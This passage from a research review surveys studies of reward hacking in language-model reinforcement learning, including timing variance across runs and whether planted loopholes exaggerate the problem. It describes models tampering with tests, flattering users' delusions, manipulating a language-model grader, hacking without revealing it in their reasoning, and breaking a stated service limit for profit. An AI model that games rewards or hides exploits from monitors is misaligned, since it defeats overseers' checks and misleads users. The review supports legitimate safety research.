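The rule adds a checkpoint only when the reward reaches a new high. In some of the long runs by Golechha and colleagues, the reward collapsed almost to zero before the model learned to hack again, and the rule would add no checkpoints during that collapse. It would also miss a gradual shift from honest solutions to hacks if the reward stayed flat. Where the true reward is available, it would be better to add a checkpoint whenever either reward has moved by 0.05 in either direction.

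Biddulph and Carroll trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on three tasks with flawed rewards. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and following the hint earned the reward. Another rewarded the model for agreeing with users' delusional ideas, but only when the user trusted AI. In the third, a word puzzle, the model could influence a language-model grader by leaving out criticism of its own answer. They also defined a true reward for each task but did not use it in training.

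They did 24 runs, three for each of six types of hint and three for each of the two other tasks, and tested 123 checkpoints. Training and sampling cost about $4,000, and the other models, including the judges, cost over $1,000.

The trained models often hacked without mentioning it in their reasoning. In the word puzzle, at a high hacking rate, the judge found the hack mentioned in the reasoning for about 1% of hacked answers. These hacks are simple enough to need no reasoning, so the result may not apply to complicated exploits. The figures also depend on the judge. For sycophancy at the highest hacking rates, the team estimates that a stronger judge would have found the hack in 75% of cases instead of 45%.

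One proposal is to optimize the system prompt instead of the model's weights, so that the strategy appears as readable instructions. In tests of this method, prompts that caused frequent hacking usually described the hack openly.

### How much the timing varies between runs

A single run gives a poor estimate of when hacking begins. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured this in *SimHack* with 325 runs of Qwen3 0.6B and 4B models on LeetCode problems. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks.

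Each of eight 4B recipes had ten runs that differed only in the random seed. Predictions of the median onset of reward hacking in five of the runs, based on the other five, were off by 24% on average. A safety study that compares two recipes with one run each could easily be wrong about which starts hacking first.

Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that tracks, for each problem, the probability of a correct answer, a hack or another failure. After they fitted it to ten runs of the 0.6B model, it predicted when hacking began in the 4B runs with an error of 11%.

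The starting rate of hacking was a poor predictor of how soon a model reached the halfway point, since some models that hacked more at first took longer. Training with more answers per problem could make hacking start earlier. If a model hacks 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 15% chance of containing at least one hack, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. Under GRPO, a lone success also gets a larger advantage in the group of 64 (7.9) than in the group of 16 (3.9).

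Starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many other problem orders, perhaps because honest successes became rare later. The four orders the team selected with the simulator delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 97% compared with four standard orders.

These runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours and produced over 19 million rollouts. Deng and colleagues plan to release the step-by-step records, which would let others study how reward hacking begins without training their own models.

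### Whether planted loopholes exaggerate the problem

Researchers design these runs to produce hacking. They leave a loophole in the test, make honest success difficult, and sometimes describe the loophole to the model. A 96% hacking rate under those conditions is weak evidence of how often ordinary runs produce hacking.

Khalifa and colleagues reply that their loophole copies a real one, since other researchers have documented models tampering with tests in companies' training environments. They didn't plant the bad SFT examples in their main experiment, because o4-mini cheated without encouragement. They concede that many systems hide the tests from the model, which would block this loophole.

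Golechha and colleagues argue that text about reward hacking could easily end up in a developer's pretraining data, so their document runs reflect a plausible scenario. They admit that the runs are unrealistic in other ways, because they didn't mix the documents with ordinary text and the three tricks, which work on every problem, are easy to memorize. They suspect, reasonably but without testing it in these runs, that more varied loopholes would cause more misalignment, because the model would have to learn a general habit of seeking reward.

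A loophole can also provoke reward hacking when it exists in only some training tasks. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on tasks that required staying within a stated limit on the use of an outside service. Breaking the limit earned more than any permitted strategy in only a quarter of the training tasks. After 128 updates, the model broke the limit for profit in 97.9% of attempts on such tasks. However, Shen had selected those tasks because the violation earned more, and accidental loopholes may be less profitable or harder to find.

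Planting a loophole isn't always enough to produce reward hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, on which hacking was harder to produce with reinforcement learning than the group had expected. This result and the six models that did not exploit the loophole in Countdown-Code suggest that whether hacking emerges depends heavily on the starting model.

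The hacking rates from these runs are therefore best read as comparisons between conditions. Removing 190 examples took one model's rate from 96% to almost zero, which is informative even if neither rate would hold in a commercial run. *Maco-RL* provides better evidence that hacking also happens without planting, but it doesn't report how often.

Olmo 3 would be a good place to measure that, because some of its model-written coding tests probably contain accidental loopholes. A group could rerun the code version of RL-Zero, save every rollout, and rescore the answers with independent tests that the model never trains on. According to *Signed RL Environments* (2026), a project called CATCH already labels hacks this way, by comparing a vulnerable checker's results with those of an independent audit.
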